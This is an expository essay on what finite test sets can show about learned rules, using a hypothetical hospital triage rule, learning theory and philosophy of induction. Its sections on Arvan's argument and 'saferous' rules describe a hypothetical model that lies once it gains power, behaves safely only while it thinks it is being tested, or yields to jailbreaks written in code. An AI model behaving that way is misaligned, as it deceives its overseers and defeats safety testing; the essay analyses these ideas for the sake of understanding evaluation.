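# What a finite test set can and cannot show about a learned rule

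## The test score as a stand-in for behaviour in use

In machine learning, a computer derives a rule from examples instead of a person writing it. The learned rule, also called a model or a predictor, is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph or a list of symptoms, and returns an output, such as a label or a decision. A large language model is a learned rule that takes in text and returns text. Nobody can check a learned rule's answer to every input it might receive, so developers score it on a test set, a finite collection of examples that they kept out of training. Buyers, regulators and other researchers then treat the score as evidence of how the rule will behave in use. The strength of that evidence depends on several assumptions, some of which are hard to check.

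People were predicting new cases from records of old ones long before computers. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) begins with the astronomer Edmund Halley, who in 1693 used the birth and death records of the town of Breslau to make a table of survivors at each age. From it he could estimate the odds that a person of a given age would die within the year, and so price the life annuities that the English crown was then selling. Anyone who used the table for this had to assume that the English died at the same ages as the people of Breslau. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), scoring on held-out examples became the norm in the late 1980s through the American defence research agency DARPA, after years of grand promises about translation and machine vision had left the agency unsure how to judge progress.

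### A triage rule with 20 inputs

A hypothetical hospital wants a rule for sorting patients on arrival. A nurse ticks yes or no for each of 20 symptoms, and the rule answers "urgent" or "can wait". The rule can therefore receive 2^20 = 1,048,576 different inputs. The hospital has old records in which a senior doctor noted the right answer. The developers train the rule on most of these records and keep 1,000 for the test, so the test covers at most 1,000 of the possible inputs, less than 0.1%.

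The hypothesis class is the set of all rules that a given training procedure could produce. If the procedure can only produce rules that count symptoms and call a patient urgent when the count reaches some threshold, the class has 22 members, from "everyone is urgent" to "nobody is". A large neural network could in principle produce any assignment of answers to the million combinations of symptoms.

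The combinations do not turn up equally often. Fever with a cough is common, while most of the million will never walk through the door. The probabilities with which different inputs turn up in a given setting make up the distribution for that setting, and they account for the difference between two kinds of error. Test error is the share of mistakes on the test set: if the rule gets 30 of the 1,000 test patients wrong, its test error is 3%. True error is the expected share of mistakes on the whole distribution that supplied the test set:

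true error = Σ P(x) · m(x)

The sum runs over all 1,048,576 combinations, P(x) is the probability that the next patient has combination x, and m(x) is 1 if the rule's answer for x is wrong and 0 if it is right. If patients with the same symptoms can need different answers, m(x) is instead the probability that the rule's answer is wrong. Freiesleben and Zezulka use the names empirical error and expected error, and their definitions also allow measures that penalise some mistakes more than others.

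### From the training score to what people want

The hospital wants patients to get the right care, but it has only a test score. A series of quantities connects the score to that care, and each is used as a stand-in for the next.

| What people have | What it stands in for | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Training score | Test score | The rule does as well on new cases as on the cases that shaped it |
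| Test score | True error on the tested distribution | The test examples played no part in making or choosing the rule, they are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them |
| True error on the tested distribution | Error in use | The same inputs turn up with the same probabilities and have the same right answers, or the rule errs equally often despite the differences |
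| Error in use | What people want | The recorded answers are the ones that matter, and the error measure weighs mistakes as the people affected would |

The training score is the weakest evidence of how a rule will behave in use. A rule that stored every training record and answered "can wait" to any other combination would make no mistakes in training, provided no two records conflicted, but would be useless at the front desk. *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning* (2021) points out that recent models can memorise their training data perfectly, so researchers rely on a separate test set for assurance. Over-fitting means doing better on the examples used for training or selection than on fresh examples from the same distribution. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) notes that in medicine and other fields where data are scarce or expensive,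 setting some aside for a test may not be reasonable. A hospital in that position has to use the same records to train the rule and to estimate how it will perform.

Freiesleben and Zezulka list the three conditions in the table for inferring true error from a test score. The first fails if test records, or near copies of them, end up in the training data (contamination). It can also fail if the team scores many rules on the same 1,000 patients and uses earlier scores to guide later choices (adaptive reuse). The second condition is called i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed". It would fail if all the test records came from one week of a flu epidemic, when one patient had often infected the next. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that nobody can test this condition directly; it serves as a guide to collecting data. Sometimes it plainly does not hold. The weather at noon resembles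 the weather at eleven, for example, so WeatherBench, a standard test for forecasting models, separates training from test data by date.

Suppose that all three conditions hold, and that the triage rule's only mistake is assigning every patient who is confused but has no fever to wait, when all of them are urgent. If 1 in 100 patients at the tested hospital fits that description, the rule's true error is 1%. At a second hospital with many more elderly patients, the figure might be 1 in 10, which would make the error 10%. The test gave a fair estimate for the first hospital. A difference between the distribution tested and the one met in use is called distribution shift. It can also involve a change in the right answers, as when a new disease makes a once harmless symptom urgent. Freiesleben and Zezulka count climate change as a large shift of this general kind for weather models, and they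 know of no test of those models under drastically different atmospheric conditions.

A rule can have a low error rate in use and still do badly at what people care about, because the error rate depends on what someone chose to count as an error. ImageNet, for years the leading test of image recognition, counts a rule as correct if any of its five guesses matches the single recorded label of a photograph. Freiesleben and Zezulka give the example of a photograph labelled "miniature schnauzer". A rule that guesses miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan gets full marks, while one that guesses two neighbouring breeds of schnauzer, a terrier, a mailbox and a street sign gets none, even if the picture shows a dog sitting in a street. The same problem has practical consequences in weather forecasting. GraphCast, a neural network, beat the leading physics-based forecasting system on several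 WeatherBench measures, but it often produces blurred forecasts at longer range, and the standard measures tend to penalise missed storms too little. The triage score has the same defect, since it counts a missed heart attack and a sore throat needlessly treated as urgent as one mistake each.

### Proxies under pressure

Each quantity in the left-hand column of the table is a proxy, a measure used in place of the thing that matters. Proxies are unavoidable and often serve well. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its link with the goal once people select or optimise for that measure. In July 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, remarked in a paper for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Central banks had been targeting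 whichever measure of the money supply had tracked incomes most steadily, and the link then broke down worst for the chosen measure. In his own account, reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart describes the remark as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation.

Others have since used the phrase much more broadly. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) suspect that its meaning has become ambiguous, and they distinguish four mechanisms that go by the name. Under their usefully narrow core definition, a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse.

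Machine learning applies this sort of pressure by design. Training adjusts a rule until its training score is good, so that score is then poor evidence of how well the rule works. Developers then compare finished rules by test score and keep the best one, which puts pressure on the test score too, though usually less. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, reports critics' worry that researchers competing on a shared test will over time build models that exploit quirks of its data. Distribution shift is a separate problem. The second hospital's patients were older for reasons unrelated to the rule or its score, so the test score would have been misleading there even if nobody had tried to raise it.

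### Identifying a rule and estimating its error

People often confuse two questions about a test. The first is whether it identifies the rule that training produced, meaning its output for every possible input. The second is whether it estimates how often that rule errs on a given distribution.

The triage test cannot identify the learned rule, because two rules can agree on all 1,000 test patients and give opposite answers on every remaining combination, of which there are at least 1,047,576. It may still estimate the rule's overall error rate quite well. Similarly, a poll of 1,000 voters gives a fair idea of a candidate's support without revealing how any particular person outside the sample will vote. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) states that, for any fixed rule, the average error on a random sample is an unbiased estimate of the error on the whole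 distribution. This means that overestimates and underestimates cancel out over many possible samples. Error bounds describe how far a single sample's estimate is likely to stray. The guarantee requires a rule fixed independently of the sample, so it does not cover one that someone chose for its score on that same sample.

Two rules can get the same test score but behave differently in use. For example, two triage rules might differ only on a rare group that makes up 1 in every 10,000 patients, with the first rule right about everyone in the group and the second wrong about all of them. A random test of 1,000 patients has a 0.9999^1000, or about 90%, chance of including nobody from the group, so the two rules will most likely get identical scores. Missing the group barely affects the score as an estimate of overall error, since the rules' true error rates differ by only 0.01 percentage points.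 But for a patient in the group, the choice of rule determines whether the triage decision is right.

A good score doesn't show that the rule "has learned triage", but it is still informative even though a million combinations went untested. It gives an estimate, which is enough when the patients in use resemble the patients in the test and the average number of mistakes is what matters. The estimate is not enough when the mix of patients may change, when someone can choose inputs deliberately, or when a single rare mistake would be a disaster.

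With only 20 symptoms, an engineer with access to the program could identify its rule exactly by printing its answer for all 1,048,576 combinations, although a doctor would still have to say which answers were right. This quickly becomes impossible as inputs get larger. The Perceptron, a 1957 image-sorting machine that Hardt and Recht describe, read pictures of 20 by 20 pixels. Even if every pixel could only be black or white, there would be 2^400 possible pictures, a number with 121 digits.

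### What different kinds of evidence can add

Different forms of evidence bear on different parts of the chain. A theorem covers every rule and distribution that meets its premises, including rules nobody has built yet, and only a theorem can show that an inference from a score is impossible in principle. But a theorem cannot show whether its premises hold at a particular hospital, and, as noted above, there is no direct way to check the i.i.d. condition.

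In a controlled experiment, researchers change one thing and keep everything else the same. They might train the same kind of model twice from different random starting points, or collect a second test set using the same procedure as the first and score the existing models on it. This lets them measure how large a failure is and sometimes identify its cause. The results are shown only for the systems tested, so a finding about image classifiers may not hold for language models.

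An audit inspects an existing test or system for defects. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite one audit's estimate that about 20% of ImageNet's images have more than one plausible label, although the test accepts only one. No theorem about sampling could have revealed this, because the defect is in what the test counts as correct. However, an audit of one test is weak evidence about another.

Deployed systems supply the most direct evidence about error in use and about whether people got what they wanted, but they are also the hardest to learn from. When a triage rule does worse than expected, the patients, the staff and the way nurses tick the boxes may all have changed since the test, and nobody can rerun the year with only one of them altered. The right answer may also never be known. If the rule tells a patient to wait and the patient gives up and goes home, there is no record of whether the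 rule was wrong. Weather forecasts are easier to check because the actual weather is observed later. WeatherBench by default scores models on the most recent year of data, so over-fitting to one year's public test would show up in the next year's scores.

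## Theory: how many different rules pass the same test

### Counting the rules

A triage rule answers "urgent" or "can wait" for each of the 1,048,576 combinations of symptoms, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible rules, a number with 315,653 digits. Suppose that the 1,000 test patients all have different combinations and that a rule gets every one of them right. This perfect score doesn't determine the answers for the other 1,047,576 combinations, so 2^1,047,576 rules would earn it. Only about one possible rule in 10^301 passes the test, but the number of rules that pass still has 315,352 digits.

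For any patient whose combination was not in the test, exactly half of the passing rules give "urgent" and half give "can wait", because each passing rule can be paired with another that differs from it only for that patient. Rules with a test error of exactly 3% outnumber those with a perfect score by a factor of about 2 × 10^57, which is the number of ways to choose which 30 of the 1,000 patients a rule gets wrong.

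Fewer rules can pass the test if the training procedure can produce only a few of them. Suppose it can produce only the 22 rules that count symptoms and compare the total with a threshold. If the test includes a patient with three symptoms who can wait and another with four who is urgent, only one of the 22 rules can get both right. If the learned rule gets a perfect score, we then know its answer for all million combinations of symptoms, but not whether those answers are correct. A doctor who treats anyone with crushing chest pain as urgent, whatever their other symptoms, is not counting symptoms, so each of the 22 rules will give a different answer from hers for some patients.

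### No free lunch

The same arithmetic applies to the complete list of right answers for all million combinations, which the rule is supposed to match. The hospital's records contain the right answers for the combinations that occur in them, and every way of filling in the rest is consistent with those records. In 1996 the computer scientist David Wolpert published what became known as the no-free-lunch theorem. It shows that every learning method has the same expected error on cases outside its data, averaged over all possible lists of right answers with equal weight. With two possible answers, that error is 50%, so a neural network, averaged this way, does no better than a coin toss or a method that always picks the opposite of the network's answer.

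Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give a version that needs only counting. Suppose there are n possible inputs and k possible outputs, and someone has seen the right output for m of the inputs. Then k^(n−m) functions fit the observations. For any unseen input, each of the k outputs is given by exactly k^(n−m−1) of those functions.

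In their example, the inputs and outputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 18. The function is known to give 4 for input 4, 8 for input 8 and 11 for input 11, and the task is to predict its output for 0. About 288 quintillion functions fit these three observations, and they divide equally among the 19 possible outputs for 0. Most people would guess 0, from f(x) = x. Another function that fits is the remainder when x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11) is divided by 19, because the product is zero at 4, 8 and 11. It gives 9 for input 0.

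Small classes of functions over-fit less, but learning theory does not determine which small class to use. The rule f(x) = x could be defended as a member of a small class, the 361 straight lines, but Ebtekar and colleagues construct another class of 361 functions, all of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b, that contains the rival. If the truth is a straight line, the first class does well and the second badly, and the reverse holds if the truth is the rival.

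This result depends on the uniform average, which gives a truth in which fever and chest pain matter the same weight as one in which a coin toss decided the right answer for each combination. Nearly all the truths on the list look like the coin-tossed one. Medicine isn't like that, and a test can provide evidence that it isn't. If the right answers were coin tosses, a rule fixed in advance would have less than one chance in 10^243 of getting 30 or fewer of the 1,000 patients wrong. A team that sees such a score has excellent grounds for rejecting the assumption that they were.

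To favour one answer for an untested patient, the team has to give some possible truths more weight than others. Rejecting equal weights does not tell the team which weights to use instead, and it cannot find them by counting. In machine learning, inductive bias means whatever makes a learner prefer one rule to another that fits the data equally well. The theorem shows that a learner with no such preference cannot do better than chance outside its data.

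### Hume, Goodman and Kripke

Philosophers reached similar conclusions without counting rules. In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), David Hume considered how we infer unobserved cases from observed ones. A hospital that expects its rule to work next month assumes that next month's patients will resemble those it has tested. Logic does not guarantee this, since they could differ without contradiction. The past success of similar assumptions cannot justify it either, because expecting that success to continue already assumes that unobserved cases will resemble observed ones.

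Ebtekar and colleagues express this circularity as a calculation. They treat each past learning problem as a single observation and the next problem as the unseen case. The same count then shows that every possible next problem is still equally represented among the possibilities. They also imagine an endless population of creatures, each born with a random function from the 19 numbers to the 19 numbers. Each day, only the creatures that answer that day's question correctly survive. After three days, all the survivors have answered three questions correctly, but only 1 in 19 of them survives a new question on the fourth day, because the initial population had no bias for selection to act on.

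In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, Nelson Goodman grants that people may project patterns into the future and asks which patterns they should project. He calls this question the "new riddle of induction".

1. Choose some future time t. Call an object "grue" if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue.
2. All the emeralds that people have examined so far are green. They are also all grue, because the examinations took place before t.
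3. The observations therefore fit "all emeralds are grue" as well as they fit "all emeralds are green".
4. The two hypotheses disagree about any emerald that nobody examines until after t.
5. So the pattern "all observed emeralds have this property, therefore all emeralds have it" leads to contradictory predictions.

Goodman argued that "grue" can't be dismissed because its definition mentions a time, since which definitions mention a time depends on the starting vocabulary. Let "bleen" be the counterpart of "grue" with the colours swapped. Someone brought up on "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention a time to define "green", as "grue if examined before t, and bleen otherwise". Goodman's solution was to favour predicates with a long record of use in predictions, which he called entrenched. Entrenchment describes human habits of speech fairly well, but it helps less with a neural network,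 because training need not produce a rule that follows the categories people are used to.

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke asks which rule a person has been following. Suppose a woman who has never added numbers as large as 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic objects that by "plus" she had always meant "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise, so she should have answered 5.

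She cannot refute this from her past sums, which are the same under both operations. Recalling that she was taught to count two heaps together doesn't help, because the sceptic can give "count" an equally deviant meaning. She also cannot appeal to how she is disposed to answer, because her dispositions are finite and include mistakes, whereas the rule for addition covers every pair of numbers and determines which answers are mistakes. The sceptic concludes that no fact about her made it true that she meant plus.

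Part of this worry disappears for a computer program, since anyone can type in 68 + 57 and see the output. The rest remains when developers describe in general terms what the program has learned. Suppose a triage rule gives the same answer as the senior doctor for patients with up to 14 symptoms, and "can wait" for patients with 15 or more. If no test patient had more than 14, the developers might well report that the rule "follows the doctor's judgement". Yet it would send away patients with any of 21,700 combinations of symptoms, and many of them would be gravely ill.

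### Arvan's argument about language models

The philosopher Marcus Arvan has used these puzzles to argue that trying to align language models, which means making their behaviour conform to human values, is hopeless. He made the case in the journal *AI & Society* and restated it for readers of *Scientific American* in "AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals" (Arvan, 2025).

1. Language models are so complex that researchers have to infer what function a model has learned from observations of its outputs and its internal activity.
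2. The observations are finite, while the prompts and situations that the model could meet are unlimited.
3. For every aligned function that fits the observations, infinitely many misaligned functions fit them too, each behaving well until some condition that has not yet occurred.
4. Before such a condition occurs, then, no observation can show that the model has learned the aligned function.
5. The misaligned functions vastly outnumber the aligned ones, so misalignment is always vastly more probable than alignment.

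As an example, he compares "tell humans the truth" with a function under which the model tells the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and lies from then on. Every observation made before that date fits both. The date has passed, but the argument works just as well with a later one.

Arvan also makes a point that doesn't depend on infinitely many functions. No language model has ever had power over humanity, so no safety test has shown what one would do with it. Researchers can only simulate the situation and hope that the results carry over. This distribution shift is a serious problem because a failure would do the most damage in the situation that hasn't been tested.

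### From a count to a probability

To conclude from the large number of misaligned functions that misalignment is more probable, one has to assume that training is equally likely to produce any function that fits the observations. But training produces some functions far more readily than others. Similarly, a lottery machine that holds a million black balls and one white ball could be built to release the white one nine times out of ten.

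When there are infinitely many functions, it is unclear how to compare the number of aligned ones with the number of misaligned ones. Both collections are infinite, the aligned one because a model can vary the wording of its harmless answers without end, and two infinite collections have no natural ratio. The comparison does make sense in the triage example, which is finite. Suppose that 100 untested combinations are signs of a heart attack, and call a rule safe if it answers "urgent" for all of them. Only 1 in 2^100 of the rules that pass the test, or about 1 in 10^30, is safe. If training were equally likely to return any passing rule, the hospital would be right to expect one that fails to mark some heart attacks as urgent.

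But the same assumption would also mean that the rule's answer for every untested patient is as random as a coin toss, including for those with a sore throat and a runny nose. Almost all possible strings of characters are gibberish, so a language model drawn uniformly from the functions that fit past observations would almost certainly answer any new prompt with gibberish. Language models regularly answer new prompts with sentences, which shows that training does not draw functions uniformly. The assumption does not favour the scheming model in Arvan's example either, since competent lies are as rare among the possible outputs as competent honest answers.

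Assuming that every hypothesis consistent with the evidence is equally likely would defeat all induction. Everything physicists have observed about gravity is consistent with its lasting forever, but also with its stopping in 2027, in 2028, or in any later year. If we judged by the number of hypotheses, gravity would almost certainly stop at some point. But infinitely many hypotheses cannot all have the same positive probability, because their total would be infinite, not 1. Some must get less weight than others, and the argument gives no reason to put the lower weights on the well-behaved ones, such as gravity lasting forever.

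The argument would also undermine Arvan's proposed remedy of keeping AI systems in line as societies do with people, through policing, military force and social incentives. The evidence that deterrence works is finite too, so it fits both the hypothesis that people respond to penalties and the hypothesis that they do so only until some future date.

Arvan's argument shows only that finite observation cannot exclude every misaligned function. A defender of Arvan could object that gravity is a poor comparison, because physicists have found that simple laws tend to hold, whereas a language model comes from an intricate training process that may have had side effects its developers never intended. The objection is reasonable, but it makes the dispute about which functions training tends to produce, and we cannot settle that by counting functions.

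### Weighting rules by simplicity

One way to assign unequal weights is to favour simple rules, a policy usually called Ockham's razor. Ray Solomonoff gave it a mathematical form in 1964. He treated each rule as a computer program in binary code and gave a program L bits long a weight of 2^−L, which is the probability of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. Each additional bit halves the weight, so a long program gets very little. A weighting set before any data come in is called a prior.

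Suppose that two rules both get every test patient right. The test then leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. If the second rule is the first plus an exception that takes 20 extra bits to describe, it starts out 2^20 = 1,048,576 times less probable and stays that way. Picking out one combination of 20 symptoms takes 20 bits. Arvan's exception depends on an exact minute, and a century has about 53 million minutes, so naming one takes about 26 bits. That makes the exception about 67 million times less probable, before counting the bits that describe the lying.

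These penalties apply to each exception separately. There are over a million possible rules of the form "follow the standard rule except for this one untested combination", and their combined weight would nearly equal that of the standard rule if no bits were needed to write "except". If writing it takes five bits, the chance that the rule has an exception somewhere is roughly 1 in 33. A simplicity prior therefore gives the hospital strong grounds for trusting the rule with any particular patient, but much weaker grounds for believing that it has no flaws. Whether the rule has any flaw may be the important question for a system in which one failure would be a catastrophe.

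The figures also depend on the programming language. In a language with "grue" built in, "green" would need the additional clause. An interpreter lets a machine built for one language run code written in another, so the lengths of corresponding programs differ by no more than the length of the interpreter. That difference hardly matters when one rule is a million bits longer than another, but it can easily outweigh a gap of 20 bits.

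Ebtekar and colleagues concede that "simplicity" can stand for any preference unless the language is restricted in some way. They propose measuring length relative to a computer that already has access to everything its user knows, including existing languages and data. They prove that no predictor whose code lacks information about the future data can do much better than a Solomonoff-style predictor with that access.

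This assurance is weaker than it may seem. No computer can carry out the ideal method, and Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot be sure it will predict accurately. They can show only that realistic alternatives are not much better. Their theorem also applies to performance measured by log loss, a score for stated probabilities. They show that the guarantee fails when performance is measured by counting mistakes, as the hospital does for its triage rule.

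The prior that a careful observer ought to hold is also different from the bias of an actual training process. The evidence about that bias is encouraging but incomplete. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Buzaglo and others about wide neural networks, which have many units in each layer. It shows that a disproportionate share of the possible settings of such a network compute functions that a much narrower network could also compute. This is a kind of preference for simplicity. It is not yet known whether the preference extends to short programs in general, or what it implies for the methods engineers use to train networks.

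### Exceptions that are cheap to describe

A prior that favors simple rules protects against exceptions that take many bits to specify, but some exceptions take very few. The triage rule that goes wrong at 15 or more symptoms needs only a threshold between 0 and 20, which takes fewer than five bits. Ignoring the fixed number of bits needed to write "except", the prior makes this rule about 20 times less probable than the standard one. An exception for a single arbitrary patient would make the rule a million times less probable, yet it would affect only one combination of symptoms, while the threshold exception affects 21,700. The number of bits needed to specify a fault therefore has little to do with how much harm it does.

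Ebtekar and colleagues adapt Goodman's puzzle to AI safety. Let E be any condition that holds throughout training but stops holding once the system is in use, and let "saferous" mean "safe while E holds, dangerous otherwise". Developers who reward safe answers during training also reward saferous ones, because the two are the same on every training example. Ebtekar and colleagues add that most jailbreaks (prompts that get a language model to give answers it was trained to refuse) can be seen as introducing such a condition. For example, a model might refuse a harmful request in plain English but comply when the same request is written in an unusual code.

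A saferous rule is more probable the fewer bits the system needs to represent E. Specifying an exact minute in the next century takes many bits. But a language model has to track many features of its situation to predict text well, such as which language it is reading, whether it is in the middle of an exam, and roughly what year it is. If the model already represents a feature, a rule that refers to it may need only a few more bits. This is especially worrying if E is "this looks like a test", since some models can recognise tests. The dangerous half of the rule also has to be specified, and a complicated hidden aim would take additional bits. However, a rule under which the system merely stops applying its safety training outside familiar conditions might need little description beyond E itself.

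The rejoinder therefore supports part of Arvan's concern without relying on his arithmetic. No general result shows that misalignment is more probable than alignment, or less. Which is more probable depends on two things that experimenters can investigate: which conditions differ between training and use, and how readily a given training method produces rules that depend on those conditions.

### What a proof can add

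Testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried, while a mathematical proof can cover all of them. In 1994 Intel had to recall its Pentium processor, at a cost of about $475 million, because it got certain divisions wrong. Intel could not have ruled out such a fault by testing every division. There are 2^128 pairs of 64-bit numbers, and a million chips that each checked a billion divisions a second would need about 10^16 years to get through them. Any set of test divisions that Intel could have run was consistent with countless circuits that failed on other divisions, so if Arvan's argument were sound for every kind of evidence, nobody could ever have good grounds for trusting a chip to divide.

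Intel turned to formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that a design meets its specification. Long division illustrates how a proof can deal with so many cases at once. The procedure begins with a quotient of zero and a remainder equal to the number being divided. At each step it subtracts the divisor from the remainder some number of times and adds that number to the quotient. So the following equation holds at the start, and every step preserves it:

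number = quotient × divisor + remainder

If the procedure stops only when the remainder is at least zero and smaller than the divisor, the quotient must be right. This argument doesn't depend on which numbers are divided, so it covers every pair. A proof about a real circuit also has to show that the hardware carries out each step as described, and this part of the proof would reveal a design fault.

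Proofs also have limits. They apply to the design, and a physical chip can still overheat or leave the factory damaged. They also need an exact specification, and while one exists for division, nobody has written one for "acts in accordance with human values". Finally, engineers chose the structure of a division circuit and can reason about it step by step, whereas training sets the numbers inside a neural network without producing a comparable explanation of what they do.

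It is sometimes easier to build a system around a provable property. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes a filter that checks each output of a model against an exact criterion and substitutes an approved output when the check fails. For triage, the criterion could be that nobody with chest pain waits. A programmer would add one line that changes the answer to "urgent" whenever the nurse has ticked the chest pain box. Anyone who reads that line can confirm that the system marks all 524,288 combinations with chest pain as urgent, however opaque the network is.

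The proof covers only that criterion, and the filter can make the system less accurate in other respects. Melo and colleagues also warn that checking single outputs guarantees little about an agent, a system that runs a model repeatedly and acts on the results.

Two preprints from 2026 argue that nobody can certify alignment in general. Both rely on Rice's theorem (1953), which concerns properties of what programs compute. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, also argues that no procedure can approve only aligned systems, approve all of them, and finish in a practical time, although any two of these are possible together. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*,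 extends the impossibility to systems that rewrite themselves, since no algorithm can determine in general whether a safety property will survive the next rewrite. These results rule out a method that works for every program, but they still allow proofs about particular programs, such as an engineer's proof that a division circuit is correct. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a verifier could check one fixed system at one moment. Agarwal acknowledges that the undecidability result doesn't apply to today's language models, which have fixed context windows and finite precision, and that the obstacle for them is the worst-case computing time of verification. Agarwal's separate argument from finite evidence assumes a verifier that sees only a system's outputs. Its main example is a rule that outputs 1 for numbers above a hidden threshold and counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. If every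 query misses the interval between 0.04 and 0.06, the verifier cannot tell whether a rule with a threshold in that interval is aligned, but an engineer who can read the threshold in the program can compare it with 0.05.

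## Theory: what a clean test proves about one fixed rule

Testing a triage rule on 1,000 random patients gives a reliable estimate of its true error, even though a vast number of bad rules would get all 1,000 right. The estimate is reliable because the hospital tests only one rule, which it chose before drawing the patients. A rule that errs on 10% of patients has less than one chance in 10^45 of getting all 1,000 right, and nobody could have deliberately picked a bad rule that suits those patients without seeing the test first.

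### Hoeffding's inequality

In 1963 the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published an inequality that limits how far an average of independent observations is likely to stray from its expected value. For a rule fixed in advance, n independent test cases and any margin ε, it gives:

chance that test error and true error differ by ε or more ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

If the hospital accepts a 5% chance of being misled, it sets the right-hand side to 0.05 and solves for the margin, which gives ε = √(ln 40 / (2n)). With 1,000 patients, the margin is 4.3 percentage points. If a rule gets 30 of the 1,000 wrong, its test error is 3%, and the hospital can conclude that the rule's true error is at most 7.3%.

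The 5% refers to the draw of patients. If many hospitals each tested a fixed rule this way, at most about 1 in 20 would get a score more than 4.3 points from the truth, and no hospital could tell from its score alone whether it was one of them.

The proof is short and shows where each assumption is used. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives it roughly as follows.

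1. Let X be the number of mistakes on the test minus the expected number. The aim is to limit the chance that X reaches nε.
2. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative has at most a 1 in 10 chance of reaching ten times its average, and likewise for any other multiple. X can be negative, but e^(λX) cannot, for any positive number λ. So the chance that X reaches nε is at most the average of e^(λX) divided by e^(λnε).
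3. X is a sum with one term for each patient, so e^(λX) is a product with one factor for each patient. Because the patients are independent, the average of the product equals the product of the averages.
4. Each patient adds either no mistake or one, and a calculation known as Hoeffding's lemma shows that each factor then averages at most e^(λ²/8).
5. The chance is therefore at most e^(nλ²/8 − λnε). Choosing λ = 4ε makes this as small as possible, namely e^(−2nε²). The same argument covers a test with too few mistakes, and adding the two chances gives the factor of 2.

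This argument doesn't depend on how many rules training could have produced, the size of the network, or the shape of the distribution. A clean test on the same 1,000 patients gives the same margin for a rule that counts symptoms as for a neural network with a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

The exponential makes large deviations very unlikely. For 1,000 patients, Chebyshev's inequality, an older result, limits the chance that the test error is off by 10 points or more to 2.5%, while Hoeffding's inequality limits it to about 1 in 240 million. High precision still requires many patients, because the margin shrinks only with the square root of n. A margin of one point takes about 18,400 patients, and a tenth of a point takes 1.8 million.

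Hospitals usually draw test records from an archive without putting any back, which makes the draws slightly dependent. Hoeffding proved that the inequality still holds. If the first few hundred records contain an unusually large share of hard cases, a smaller share remains in the archive, so later draws tend to bring the average back toward that of the whole archive.

The inequality also has to hold for rules that are wrong half the time, whose scores vary the most, so an exact binomial calculation gives a tighter result for a rule that errs rarely. With 30 mistakes in 1,000, the 95% interval for the true error runs from about 2.0% to 4.3%. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, argued that researchers should start reporting classification results with a bound of this kind.

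### Why the training score needs a different bound

The same formula isn't valid for the training records, as *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), a doctoral thesis, shows. For every rule, some unlucky samples make it look much better than it is. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that these samples are rare for each rule, but it doesn't identify them. Training chooses the rule after seeing the sample, so every possible sample could be an unlucky one for the rule that training would choose from it, and the inequality would still hold.

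The textbook gives an example close to this. A learner has to predict from a student's ID number whether the student's birthday falls on an odd or an even day. There are 2n students, and the learner has the birthdays of n of them. It can assign "odd" and "even" to ID numbers in any way, so it can always fit its data perfectly. But it has seen at most half of the students and can only guess about the rest, so its true error is at least 25%.

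The usual repair is the union bound, which relies on the fact that the chance of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their separate chances. If training can produce M different rules, the hospital allows each of them a 5%/M chance of a misleading score, so that the total stays at 5%. With probability 95%, every one of the M rules then satisfies:

true error ≤ training error + √(ln(20M) / 2n)

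For 1,000 training records and a single rule, the last term is 3.9 points, which is smaller than 4.3 because the formula limits the error only from above. For the 22 rules that count symptoms it is 5.5 points, and for a million rules it is only 9.2, because the term depends on M only through its logarithm. But for all 2^1,048,576 possible triage rules it is 1,906 points, which is useless because no error rate can exceed 100%.

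The hospital can divide the 5% unequally, giving each rule a share in proportion to a weight, as long as it chooses the weights before seeing the data. With Solomonoff's weights of 2^−L for a rule L bits long, a 100-bit rule that fits 1,000 training records gets a margin of 19 points and a 1,000-bit rule gets 59. This guarantee holds even if the right answers follow no simple pattern, though the short rules then won't fit the records well.

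Many classes contain infinitely many rules. Suppose the rule gives each symptom a numerical weight and calls a patient urgent when the total passes a threshold. The weights can be any real numbers, so M is infinite. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis showed that on any finite set of patients, all these weightings together can produce only a finite number of different lists of answers, so the union bound can be taken over the lists instead of the rules. The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of inputs for which its rules can produce every possible list of answers. For weighted sums of p symptoms it is p + 1, which gives 21 for the triage rule.

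One standard version of the resulting bound appears in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026). With VC dimension d and a 5% chance of failure, its margin is:

√((8/n) · [d · ln(2en/d) + ln 80])

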